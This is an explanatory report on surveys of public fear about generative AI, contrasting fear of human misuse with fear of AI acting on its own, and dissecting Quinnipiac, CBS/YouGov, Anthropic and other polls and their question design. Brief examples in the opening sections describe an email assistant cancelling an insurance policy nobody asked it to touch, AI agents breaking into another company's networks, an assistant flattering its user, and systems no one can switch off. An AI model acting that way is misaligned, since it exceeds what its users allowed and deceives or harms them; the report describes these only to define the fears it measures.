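# Public fears about generative AI: misuse by other people and AI acting on its own

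## Two fears about generative AI and how they are measured

Generative AI learns patterns from existing data and uses them to create new text, images, audio or other content. Examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, image generators, and programs that imitate voices. Ordinary people describe two kinds of fear about it: that someone may use AI to harm them or others, and that an AI system may do harm by itself.

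The fear of misuse is the worry that a person, group, company or state will use AI to do harm. For example, a stranger might phone a father and use a synthetic copy of his daughter's voice to cry, say she has had an accident and ask for money within the hour. The software does what the stranger wants, and the danger comes from the stranger.

The fear of autonomous AI is the worry that an AI system will cause harm that nobody directed it to cause. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant with access to her email to clear out old messages. The assistant deletes them, finds a renewal notice for her home insurance, and cancels the policy too, though nobody told it to and nobody gains from it. The fear also covers the AI systems that broke into real computer networks in 2026, and machines that no one could ever switch off.

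Both fears are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Respondents rated problems from a set of thirteen that AI might cause. They rated four as both likely to affect people around the world within ten years and important to manage: AI-assisted surveillance, fake and harmful content online, AI cyberattacks, and threats to data privacy. Most of these involve people using AI against other people. The survey also asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. In the chapter *High-level machine intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe report that 34% expected such machines to be harmful on the whole, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. Respondents were not asked who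 or what would do the harm, so the 34% should not all be counted as afraid of autonomous AI.

### The basic terms

Several terms in this field, including "AI agent", have fairly settled definitions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research written with guidance from over 100 experts, defines an AI agent as a system that can adaptively perform complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment, with little to no human oversight. An agent might create files, take actions on the web or hand tasks to other agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has nearly the same definition and adds that an agent makes plans and copes with uncertain outcomes. If a chatbot that only answers questions gives bad advice, a person still has to act on it, whereas an agent may act without a person in between.

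Misuse is easier to define than AI acting on its own. Bengio and colleagues call it "malicious use", meaning the use of something, such as an AI system, to cause harm intentionally. The central term for the second threat is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a propensity to act in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. For example, an assistant that flatters its user to keep her online might suit the company but not her. The definition doesn't require the system to have feelings or ill will, though lay people often talk as if AI has them. Zhang (2021), in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a review of surveys from before ChatGPT, concluded that the public, unlike AI researchers,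 tends to think of AI as human-like.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Writers often attribute it to misalignment, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that there are other routes, and that people can lose control without any AI gaining it if AI causes enough disruption. Bengio and colleagues also recognise a passive form, in which a society relies on AI for so many decisions that human control gradually erodes, even if no AI rebels.

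An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. People easily confuse it with loss of control, which overlaps with it but can have other outcomes. People might regain control at great cost, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even permanent loss of control need not lead to extinction or catastrophe, since humanity could survive on the margins. Misuse can also pose an existential risk, for example if a group used AI to help build a biological weapon. A poll question about AI "ending humanity" therefore measures how bad an outcome people can imagine, but not what they think would cause it, unless the wording specifies a cause.

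### Working out what people have in mind

Security specialists write down their assumptions in a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm, by what means, to whom, and what might prevent it. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make an AI system misbehave so that its makers can fix it), describes threat models as stating assumptions about possible adversaries, their goals and the system's weaknesses. In the phone call above, the adversary is a fraudster who wants money, the means are a recording of the daughter's voice and a program that copies it, the victim is her father, and the obstacles might include a bank's checks or his habit of ringing back.

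Few people outside the security profession write down a threat model, so researchers have to infer one from what people say. They rely mostly on whom or what people name as the source of the harm, how they think the harm comes about, and who they think suffers. The technique comes from older work on computer security and privacy. *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Wash that sorted home computer users' ideas of security threats into eight "folk models", four about viruses and four about hackers. In their own study, Wang and colleagues asked 21 people to go through a hotel booking with two chatbots and then draw where their data went, thinking aloud as they drew. The drawings helped participants express beliefs they might otherwise have struggled to state.

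The wording of a remark is a less reliable guide to the source of harm than it seems. In "AI will take our jobs", the grammatical subject is AI, but employers would dismiss the workers. In "They'll use it to control us", the culprits are human but unidentified. A researcher sorting thousands of such remarks needs a rule for these cases, and the choice of rule will affect the measured balance between the two fears. It is usually clearer who suffers the harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), an analysis of reported incidents, separates people who deliberately interact with a system from those who do not. The woman with the cancelled policy belongs to the first group because she chose to use her assistant, and the father on the phone belongs to the second because he never used the voice-cloning program. Experts also distinguish harms by cause and intent, which few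 people do in conversation.

### Five ways of asking

The way researchers ask about fears affects the answers they get. The simplest method is to ask an open-ended question, let respondents answer in their own words, and sort the answers into categories afterwards. This keeps the researcher's ideas out of the answers as far as possible, but it favours whatever comes to mind quickly, such as a story in that week's news, and misses fears that people hold but don't think of on the spot. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* also reports that respondents skip open-ended questions more often than closed ones. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, attributed the dominance of closed questions to the cost and difficulty of coding open answers, and set up an experiment to test the long-standing claim that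 open answers capture the concerns that matter to people.

A closed list is a set of named harms that respondents rate or tick. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, used one to ask American adults how "concerned or worried" they were about eight possible outcomes of AI. A list reminds people of fears they would not have volunteered, which may improve the measurement or distort it. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* illustrates the effect with a poll, taken after the 2008 US presidential election, about the one issue that had mattered most to people's vote. When the economy was one of five options, 58% chose it, but only 35% named it when there were no options. The effect was even larger for issues left off the list, since 43% of those answering freely named one, compared with 8% of those who heard the list.

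The format of a question also affects the figures. In a separate experiment on bad experiences such as losing a job, Pew Research Center found that asking for a yes or no on each item produced figures 8 percentage points higher on average than a tick-all-that-apply list. The order of the items from most to least common hardly changed. If the same holds for fears about AI, a ranking of harms is more reliable than any single percentage in it. YouGov found similar gaps when it asked people what they had ever drunk, and notes that it is often hard to know which figure is right without a reliable baseline. YouGov could at least check its drinks figures against the fact that practically everyone has drunk water, but surveys of fear have no equivalent check.

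In a forced choice, respondents say which of two things worries them more. (Pew Research Center also uses the term for questions that ask for a yes or no on every item in a list.) This two-way choice is the most direct way to compare fear of misuse with fear of autonomous AI, but also the most sensitive to how broadly the pollster describes each side. In January 2002, Pew asked half of a sample whether it was more important for President Bush to focus on domestic or foreign policy, and domestic policy won by 52% to 34%. For the other half, Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", and domestic policy lost by 33% to 52%. A similar reversal could occur if one poll compared "people misusing AI" with "AI getting out of control" and another replaced the first phrase with "criminals using AI to steal from you". Forced choice also doesn't measure how strong each fear is, so someone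 terrified of both threats can give the same answer as someone mildly uneasy about both.

Researchers can also measure fears by giving respondents a concrete scenario. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two formats. Some read only about a use of generative AI and said what could go wrong. Others read about a use and a failure, and described what might follow. The first format shows whether people can spot a problem unaided, which a list of risks cannot show. But the researcher chooses the setting, so a story about a chatbot in a clinic will prompt more mentions of medical errors and privacy breaches than of war or mass fraud. Details can also change answers considerably. In a January 2003 Pew survey, 68% supported military action in Iraq, but 43% did when the question mentioned that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties.

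People write online posts without being asked a question, so a pollster's wording can't influence what they say. The posts also preserve the arguments people make to each other. But they overrepresent people who post often, the interests of the forum where they gather, and whichever story is current. They leave out anyone who never writes online, including a parent who worries about voice cloning but doesn't post about it. Researchers seldom know the age, country or occupation of those who do post, and the number of posts doesn't show how many people wrote them.

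Open and closed questions also affect each other's results when they share a questionnaire. Pew warns that respondents are much more likely to mention a subject in an open answer if closed questions have already raised it. If a survey begins with six items on deepfakes (AI-made audio or images that pass for real people) and then asks people to name their greatest fear about AI, more of them are likely to name deepfakes than if the open question had come first.

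### Likely, grave and worrying

Polls often conflate how likely people think a harm is, how severe they think it would be, and how worried they are about it. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Worry need not follow from either. A mother may think a cloned-voice call is quite likely and potentially ruinous, yet stay calm because her family has agreed on a password. Her neighbour may put the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a thousand and lie awake worrying about it. The neighbour's fear would rank above the mother's in a poll about worry but far below it in a poll about likelihood.

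The scenario questionnaire measured likelihood in two steps. Participants who had named something that could go wrong rated how likely it was, then described a consequence and rated how likely that was if the first thing happened. Multiplying the two ratings gives the chance that both happen. For example, someone who gives an agent a 50% chance of acting outside its instructions, and a 10% chance of serious loss if it does, has implied a 5% chance of serious loss by that route. If asked only how likely AI is to cause serious loss, respondents would have to do this calculation in their heads, and probably not many do.

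Zhang and Dafoe's questionnaire (*Appendix B*) measured the likelihood of a global risk within ten years on one scale, from under 5% to over 95%, and its impact on another, from "minimal" to "catastrophic". Of the 573 people who considered harmful consequences of AI, about 28% put the chance at 60% or more, and about 35% thought the impact would be severe or catastrophic. Zhang and Dafoe caution against taking the likelihoods literally, because respondents may have favored the middle of the scale. The question also covered both "intended or unintended consequences" of AI, so neither figure separates misuse from AI acting on its own.

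The survey's ratings of importance are even harder to interpret. One of the thirteen problems was that AI systems might "unintentionally make decisions that go against the values of its human users", for instance by physically harming people. Another was an accidental failure of AI in military or critical infrastructure uses that killed at least a tenth of humanity. Respondents rated the second as less important. Since it would plainly matter more if it happened, Zhang and Dafoe concluded that people had rated it lower because they thought it improbable. That seems the best explanation, though not the only one. Each person saw just five of the thirteen problems, so many never compared these two. The question was also about how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage the problem, so some people might have based their answers partly on what they thought could be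 managed.

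## When pollsters ask which fear is greater

In September 2026, two American polls each asked about both fears, and in both polls more people worried about misuse than about AI acting on its own. But the pollsters asked about these fears differently. Someone who saw only the first poll might conclude that a third of Americans fear AI acting on its own, whereas in the second poll most Americans did.

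### The two polls

Quinnipiac University, which regularly polls American adults by telephone, published the first of these polls on 30 September. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% were more concerned about "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33% about "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity". Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% gave no opinion. Asked separately about the possibility that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", 73% were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%), while 25% had little or no concern.

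Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity* reports that the poll surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. A Lebanese news site is an unusual source for details of an American poll, but these figures fit Quinnipiac's other work. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) surveyed 1,316 adults in May 2026, with a margin of 3.4 points including the design effect (an allowance for the extra uncertainty that the sampling method and weighting introduce). For the September poll, the margin of error for the gap between the two answers is roughly 6 points, so a 19-point lead is well beyond what chance would produce.

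CBS News and YouGov had interviewed 2,051 adults a week earlier, from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry that people will use the models to harm others. Because both worries drew majorities, CBS must have let respondents express each one separately instead of choosing between them.

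Both polls followed weeks of alarming news, including reports that AI agents had broken into another company's systems. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* reports that 69% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos they had followed the AI companies' calls for a slowdown. Three days before its own poll began, CBS broadcast an interview in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, mentioned misuse together with models "taking actions they weren't authorized to take" (CBS News, *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Sept. 13, 2026*, 2026). Many respondents had probably heard of both dangers recently, and the balance between the two fears might be different in a quieter month.

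### What a forced choice counts

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said in the poll's release that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm. The figures show only that many more Americans put misuse first. A forced choice doesn't measure how strong each fear is, so those who chose misuse might worry about it only slightly more than about AI agents.

The question about survival gives some idea of what the 33% leaves out. Suppose that everyone who picked AI agents was also concerned about human survival. They would account for 33 of the 73 points, and the remaining 40 would have to come from people who hadn't picked agents. So at least 40% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, yet did not name agents as their greater concern. The true share could be as high as 67%, which is everyone who gave some other answer. The same reasoning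 sets limits for other combinations of answers:

| Combination of answers | Smallest possible share of adults | Largest possible share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about survival, picked AI agents | 6% | 33% |
| Concerned about survival, picked human use | 25% | 52% |
| Concerned about survival, did not pick AI agents | 40% | 67% |
| Little or no concern about survival, picked either one | 10% | 25% |

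Rounding and sampling error could move these limits by a few points. The bottom row matters because people sometimes treat answers to a forced choice as a count of people who are afraid. At least one adult in ten had little or no concern about survival but still named a greater concern, perhaps because they had a lesser harm in mind or only because an interviewer asked.

The 40% depends on including people who were only "somewhat" concerned. If only the 38% who were very concerned count, the same subtraction gives a minimum of 5%. It was also easy to answer "somewhat", since the question asked about something that "could potentially" happen, at no stated time. Pollsters who asked about the size of the risk got figures closer to 38% than to 73%. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction in an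 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 37% in a Politico poll thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity or posed a significant risk of doing so.

A more serious difficulty is that misuse can also threaten human survival. Someone who fears a virus designed with AI could say she is very concerned about human survival and still pick human use as the greater danger. In principle, all of the 40% could think this way. The subtraction therefore shows that the 33% leaves out many people who fear for human survival, but not how many of them fear autonomous AI.

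The CBS poll is better evidence on that point, because it isolated the worry about AI acting on its own. If more than half of adults have that worry and only 33% put it first, then more than 17% have it without putting it first. This comparison is rough, because the two polls used different samples and wording, but the gap is large. Some adults must also have both worries, since a majority reported each one in the CBS poll. If the figures were 60% and 70%, for example, at least 30% of adults would have both. People also care a good deal about control when they don't have to rank it against misuse. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

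### What each side of the choice covers

Quinnipiac asked about harm to "humanity" rather than harm to respondents themselves. A woman who mainly fears that a fraudster will copy her son's voice might hesitate to call that harm to humanity. She would probably still choose human use of AI because it is closer to her fear, but her answer would be the same as that of someone who fears a dictator with an army of drones.

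Americans give different answers about themselves and about everyone else. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 56% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs available, but only 21% of employed adults were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. The ABC poll found a smaller gap of the same kind: 57% called AI bad for society and 49% called it bad for them personally. If Quinnipiac had asked about harm "to you or your family", misuse might well have had a bigger lead, since fraud and fake images are easier to picture at home than an attack by AI agents. That is a guess, however, and the 52% is not a measure of personal fear.

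The two options also differ in breadth. "Humans" covers criminals, companies, armies and governments, while "autonomous AI agents" is a technical phrase for one kind of system. Some of the people who heard it on the telephone may not have known what it meant. CBS asked more plainly about AI models acting on their own. When Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism" in 2002, the majority changed sides, so a simpler phrase such as "AI getting out of control" might also have changed Quinnipiac's result. If the unfamiliar phrase made people less likely to choose the second option, the 33% is too low.

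Some harms fit neither option well. When a company gives its AI agents too much freedom and they break into someone else's computers, no human has used AI to do harm, but a respondent may still hold the company responsible. She could pick agents because they carried out the attack, or humans because they let it happen. In the same poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so many may have been inclined to blame companies. Some of the 52% may therefore fear carelessness rather than misuse.

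Job losses are equally hard to assign to either fear. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the AP that his main concern was losing work, including his own, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He also mentioned *Terminator*, in which he said "the robots came back and killed everybody". An interviewer who made him choose between misuse and AI acting on its own would learn little about what he expects to happen to him.

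Quinnipiac's figures include no category for people who are equally concerned about both, so these people had to pick a side or join the 12% without an opinion. It isn't known how many would have preferred a middle answer, but about half chose one on another question about AI. When Gallup (2026) let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 52% said so, and 9% said that it does more good than harm. Quinnipiac asked about day-to-day life and offered only the two sides. It found that 34% expected more good than harm and 53% expected more harm than good. The subjects differ a little, so the wording may explain part of the contrast. A "both equally" option would still probably have reduced both the 52% and the 33% in Quinnipiac's question about fears, but there's no way to tell which would have fallen more.

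The order of the questions might also have affected the answers. Quinnipiac's release reports the survival question first. If interviewers asked it first too, they had just invited people to think of AI itself as a threat, which would be more likely to raise the 33% than to lower it.

### Differences between groups

Politics divides Americans less on these fears than on most subjects. CBS found that views of AI don't closely follow age or partisanship. Whether people expected AI to take jobs was a better predictor, and those who did were also more pessimistic about AI in other respects. This could, in principle, make the two fears harder to compare. If expecting AI to take jobs makes people gloomier about everything AI might do, they will report more worry about both misuse and autonomous AI, however likely they think either is.

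Other polls found larger divisions, depending on the question. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans. But in the Politico poll, 17% of people on both the left and the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Young adults tend to be more pessimistic than older adults about AI's effects in general. In Gallup's survey, 47% of those under 30 said it does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier.

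Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that even among daily users, 48% said they were worried about AI. None of these breakdowns separates the fear of misuse from the fear of autonomous AI, so two groups could be equally worried about different things. For instance, daily users might fear mistakes by their own assistants, while people who avoid AI might mostly fear scams.

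### Quinnipiac's earlier polls

Quinnipiac's April 2025 release had no question about AI agents or human survival, so there are no earlier figures to compare with the 52% and the 33%. Its closest question was about misuse alone. In that poll of 1,562 adults, 86% were concerned about political leaders using AI to distribute fake or misleading information, and 63% were very concerned, compared with the 38% who were very concerned about human survival in September 2026. The comparison is loose, because misleading information from politicians is familiar and human extinction is not, and because people could be sure that the first would happen while thinking the second only possible. Still, it fits the later result, in which more people chose misuse as the greater fear. By March 2026 Quinnipiac was also asking about military uses of AI, and a slight majority opposed using it to select targets,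 according to *Public Anxiety Surges as AI Integration Outpaces Trust, New Poll Finds*.

Quinnipiac did repeat one general question, on whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm was 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) and 53% in September. The two-point fall is within the margin of error, which was 3.3 points in March. The earlier 11-point rise is too large to be chance, even though Quinnipiac's stated margin of 2.5 points for 2025 looks slightly too small. That margin is what a simple random sample of 1,562 would have, with no allowance for the design effect.

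The rise in the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was complete by March, months before AI agents broke into another company's systems in July and before the warnings of September. Those events therefore didn't cause the rise, and they didn't noticeably add to it. They may still have influenced the fear of autonomous AI, which people could easily regard as a danger to the world that has little to do with their own routines, so the daily-life question can't substitute for the missing trend. Between April 2025 and September 2026 the share expecting more harm rose by 9 points, the share expecting more good fell by 4 and the share with no opinion fell by 5, so the change seems to have come from the undecided as much as from disappointed optimists.

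In 2025, answers varied much more by income than by party. Among people in households with less than $50,000 a year, 59% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 30% in households with more than $200,000. Republicans and Democrats were only 4 points apart, at 46% and 50%. Poorer people may be more exposed to some kinds of misuse, such as an insurer or employer using AI to turn them down, and in the same poll most Americans were uncomfortable with AI screening insurance claims or job applications. But an unfair refusal might equally come from a faulty system that nobody meant to be unfair, which is another case that doesn't fit well into a choice between "humans" and "agents".

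### Outside the United States

ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports on a survey of the British public by researchers at King's College London, in which 41% of respondents were afraid of AI and 48% would rather avoid it. Only 24% thought it positive for humanity, while 39% disagreed. Much of the survey was about work. Seven in ten people worried about the economic impact, 57% expected widespread unemployment, and one in five thought AI would lead to civil unrest.

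None of the questions in ITPro's account compares misuse with AI acting on its own, so the 41% who are afraid could have employers, criminals or machines in mind. Comparing this figure with Quinnipiac's 73% also doesn't show that the British are calmer than Americans, because saying you are "afraid of AI" now is a stronger statement than saying you are somewhat concerned about what future systems could do.

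The two September polls therefore show only that Americans fear misuse more than autonomous AI, and the same balance may not hold in Britain, the European Union or Asia. People in different countries may think of different "humans" using AI. Most Americans told CBS that the United States must develop AI faster than China, and CBS News' *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms* reported that many believe other countries could use AI models to harm humans. A respondent in Seoul or Warsaw might think of a different government, or first of their own if they distrust it. A pollster who repeated Quinnipiac's question abroad would also have to translate "autonomous AI agents", and a translation that suggested robots or spies could change the result even if people's fears were the same.

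## What people tell an interviewer and what they tick on a list

When people describe in their own words what worries them about AI, most mention neither of the two fears that Quinnipiac made respondents choose between. In December 2025, Anthropic had an AI interviewer question 80,508 users of its chatbot Claude. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 13.0% of them raised malicious use and 6.7% raised existential risk, so at least 80% raised neither. More people mentioned AI making mistakes (26.7%), and more mentioned jobs and the economy (22.3%).

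At about the same time, Anthropic gave 51,993 Americans a list of 20 possible harms, and the figures were much higher. Of these people, 64% worried about job loss and 27% about a rogue AI, which was the least common worry. Misuse was a more common worry than AI acting on its own in both studies, but the size of the gap depends on what Anthropic put in each category.

### How the interviews worked

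Over one week, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to the interviewer, a version of Claude instructed to hold a conversation about AI. It asked a fixed set of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. People in 159 countries took part in 70 languages. One participant put their conversation online as *Anthropic Research Study* (2025). In it, the interviewer began by telling the participant to expect 10 to 15 minutes and listing the topics, with their vision for AI first and any concerns last.

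To find out about concerns, the interviewer asked whether AI could develop in any way that would be "contrary to your vision or what you value". The question doesn't mention danger, and it directs attention more to how companies design AI than to how criminals might use it. Someone who worries about fraudsters copying voices might not think of that as a way AI could develop. Interviewees had also just described what they wanted from AI, so those who hoped it would save them time at work probably thought first of whatever might stop it. That may be why almost as many people objected to AI refusing too much (11.7%) as raised malicious use.

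Anthropic then used Claude to sort the answers. Each person's hopes went into one main category, but their concerns could go into several. A woman who said that AI invents sources, might take her job and could help hackers would count in three categories. Interviewees raised 2.3 concerns each on average, and about 11% had none.

| Category | Share of interviewees | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
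| Unreliability | 26.7% | Invented facts and citations, other errors, the effort of checking |
| Jobs and economy | 22.3% | Unemployment, stagnant wages, inequality |
| Autonomy and agency | 21.9% | AI making decisions without oversight, people becoming passive, forced use of AI |
| Cognitive atrophy | 16.3% | Loss of skills, weaker critical thinking, students who avoid learning |
| Governance | 14.7% | Missing laws, unclear liability, too little democratic oversight |
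| Misinformation | 13.6% | Deepfakes, propaganda, loss of a shared reality |
| Surveillance and privacy | 13.1% | Mass surveillance, exploitation of data, authoritarian control |
| Malicious use | 13.0% | Hacking, scams, fraud, biological and other weapons, autonomous military uses |
| Meaning and creativity | 11.7% | AI replacing creative work or a sense of purpose |
| Overrestriction | 11.7% | Excessive safety measures, refusal of legitimate requests |
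| Wellbeing and dependency | 11.2% | Loneliness, compulsive use, AI companions in place of people |
| Sycophancy | 10.8% | AI that agrees too readily or encourages delusions |
| Existential risk | 6.7% | Uncontrollable, superintelligent or misaligned AI, human extinction |

The 13 percentages add up to 194%, and none of them measures how many people had that concern as their main one. The Indian Express' *Anthropic study reveals what users expect from AI and what worries them* reported that 26.7% called unreliability their "biggest worry", but Anthropic says many people mentioned it alongside other concerns and not as their primary one. The newspaper also ranked overrestriction lowest, although existential risk was well below it.

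The figures also depend on which part of the interview Claude sorted. The 26.7% comes from answers to the question about concerns. When Anthropic searched whole interviews for people who said unreliable AI got in the way of good decisions, it found 37%.

### Fears that fit more than one category

The "malicious use" category covers both misuse and AI acting on its own. One British interviewee in this category said, "Right now a human has to sit and decide to harm someone else," and added that without that decision, people could do more harm and still sleep better. The remark fits autonomous weapons, which Anthropic includes in the category. An army would deploy such a weapon deliberately, which makes it misuse, but no person would decide on each killing. Anthropic doesn't count these weapons separately from scams and hacking, so we don't know how much of the 13.0% reflects both fears.

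The "existential risk" category doesn't match the fear of autonomous AI either. It would include a woman who fears an AI that nobody can switch off, even if she expected humanity to survive. But if she complained that an assistant had cancelled her insurance without instructions, Claude would probably have put the complaint under unreliability, or under autonomy and agency. The autonomy and agency category covers AI making decisions without oversight, but also employers and companies forcing people to use AI.

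Even the misinformation category, which sounds like misuse, includes unintended mistakes. Anthropic illustrates it with an American's complaint about an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong.

Which of the two fears is more common could depend on how each is defined. If misuse means only malicious use, and AI acting on its own means only existential risk, about twice as many people raised misuse. If misuse also includes misinformation and surveillance, the share of people who raised at least one of the three is between 13.6%, if the groups who raised each overlap as much as possible, and 39.7%, if nobody raised more than one. By the same reasoning, adding autonomy and agency to existential risk gives a range of 21.9% to 28.6%. The two ranges overlap, so either fear could be more common under these broader definitions.

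### Twenty harms on a list

Anthropic (2026) published the second study in June as the first round of the Anthropic Public Record, a survey it plans to repeat. YouGov surveyed Americans aged 16 and over online between 1 November and 11 December 2025 and weighted their answers to match the US population. Respondents selected each harm that personally concerned them and rated their worry on a five-point scale.

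Cognitive dependency came next after job loss, with 56% worried that people will rely on AI until they can't think for themselves. Misinformation followed at 52%. Anthropic also lists criminal use and surveillance among the most common worries, and says that people cited these two and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue".

The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* reports that 27% worried about a rogue AI destroying civilization, the lowest figure on the list. Only three of the 20 harms worried a majority. Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism were not among them, so their figures must be between 27% and 50%, at most 23 points above rogue AI and possibly much closer. The Decoder concluded that Americans worry "far more" about misuse, a stronger claim than Anthropic's that they "tended to be more concerned" about it.

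The harms also differ in severity. Criminal use could mean anything from a stolen password to an attack on a hospital, while the rogue AI, as The Decoder describes it, destroys civilization. Someone who expects AI agents to break into bank networks but not to end civilization might not flag the rogue AI item. So the 27% is probably too low as a measure of everyone who fears AI acting on its own.

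Job loss ranked first in every state, with between 57% and 71% of respondents worried about it. The share of adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

### Why the list produced higher figures

One possible reason for the gap between the studies is that everyone in the first used AI, while many people in the second didn't. In the Public Record, 70% of people who didn't use AI at all were worried about job loss, compared with 54% of those who used it at work every day. The roughly 6% of Americans who used AI daily both at work and at home were less worried than the general public about every harm on the list. Anthropic thinks early adopters' outlook probably explains this.

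But the difference between users and non-users is too small to account for most of the gap. Among interviewees in North America, 24.6% raised jobs or the economy. In the Public Record, the most similar group is people who use AI at work every day, and 54% of them were worried about job loss. Plenty of Claude users don't use AI at work every day, but the groups are similar enough that a gap of nearly 30 points must come largely from the way Anthropic asked. The list named job loss, whereas interviewees had to think of it themselves, which is the same difference as in Pew's experiment on the 2008 election.

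Anthropic also set a low threshold for worry, counting everyone who chose one of the top four answers on the five-point scale, from "somewhat worried" up. The 64% therefore includes people who were only mildly worried about job loss.

The share of people counted as concerned can depend heavily on which answers count. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 survey in which the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about AI's effects on society. In that survey, 55% chose one of the two highest answers, while 79% chose an answer above the two lowest. Anthropic used an even lower threshold, counting every answer except the lowest. A higher threshold would have reduced all 20 figures, and might have changed their order if some fears are common but mild and others are rare but intense.

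The Public Record suggests that people who don't use AI are more worried about it on average. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports that, among the interviewees, those whose work AI had sped up most were more concerned about losing jobs to it. Both findings can be true. People who dislike AI may avoid it, which would explain the first finding. But a translator who now finishes a day's work in an hour also has good reason to worry about losing paid work.

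### Asking about hopes first, for an AI company

The interview asked about hopes first, which probably made people sound more positive. Anthropic acknowledges that people may have dwelt on their hopes and put less effort into later answers, and that active users have already found AI valuable enough to keep using it.

Active users have had many chances to see AI fail. Of those who discussed unreliability anywhere in the interview, 79% had seen it first-hand. Fear of losing work to AI was mostly about the future. 18% of interviewees discussed it, but only 4% had experienced or seen it. Fear of human extinction is presumably also about the future. In an interview about their own use of AI, people will therefore mention everyday failures more than remote dangers, even if the remote dangers frighten them more.

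The interviews also overrepresent rich countries. About 38,000 of the interviewees, or nearly half, came from North America and Western Europe. In sub-Saharan Africa, 18% of interviewees had no concerns, compared with 8% in North America, and Anthropic notes that people in much of the developing world worried less about abstract matters such as existential risk. Surveillance and privacy worried 17% of interviewees in Western Europe but only 7% in East Asia. The 6.7% figure for existential risk is therefore not an estimate for the world's population, or even for all AI users.

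Anthropic, which sells AI, paid for both studies. It wrote the questions and chose the categories, and its product conducted and sorted the interviews. An AI company could benefit if people blamed criminals more than AI systems. But Anthropic also campaigns for mandatory safety testing of advanced AI, and that campaign would benefit from evidence that the public fears rogue AI. It's hard to say which interest influenced the results more, if either did. Anthropic did publish the embarrassing finding that only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the Public Record.

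Anthropic believes the interviews form the largest qualitative study ever. In *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions* (Social Science Space, 2026), qualitative researchers responded with doubts about what AI can add to their work. The main weakness of the interviews is that the participants were all volunteers from among Claude's users, and interviewing more of them would not fix this.

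### The same fears in studies by others

The Clearer Thinking survey can be used to check the list, because no AI company chose the survey's items or ran it. Participants rated 16 concerns, shown in random order, from "not at all concerned" (0) to "extremely concerned" (4). The three concerns with the highest average ratings were all forms of misuse: AI misinformation, scams and manipulation of individuals, and authoritarian control. Job loss came fourth, and superintelligence, meaning AI that drastically surpasses human abilities, came 13th. The top three were ahead of the bottom 12 by more than sampling error could explain, but the order of the concerns in the middle is much less certain.

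Two other items that involve AI acting without human direction ranked well above superintelligence. "Slaughterbots", weapons that identify and kill people without meaningful human oversight, came sixth, and the gradual handing over of control to AI came seventh. Superintelligence may therefore have ranked low because it seems remote or extreme, rather than because people generally don't fear autonomous AI.

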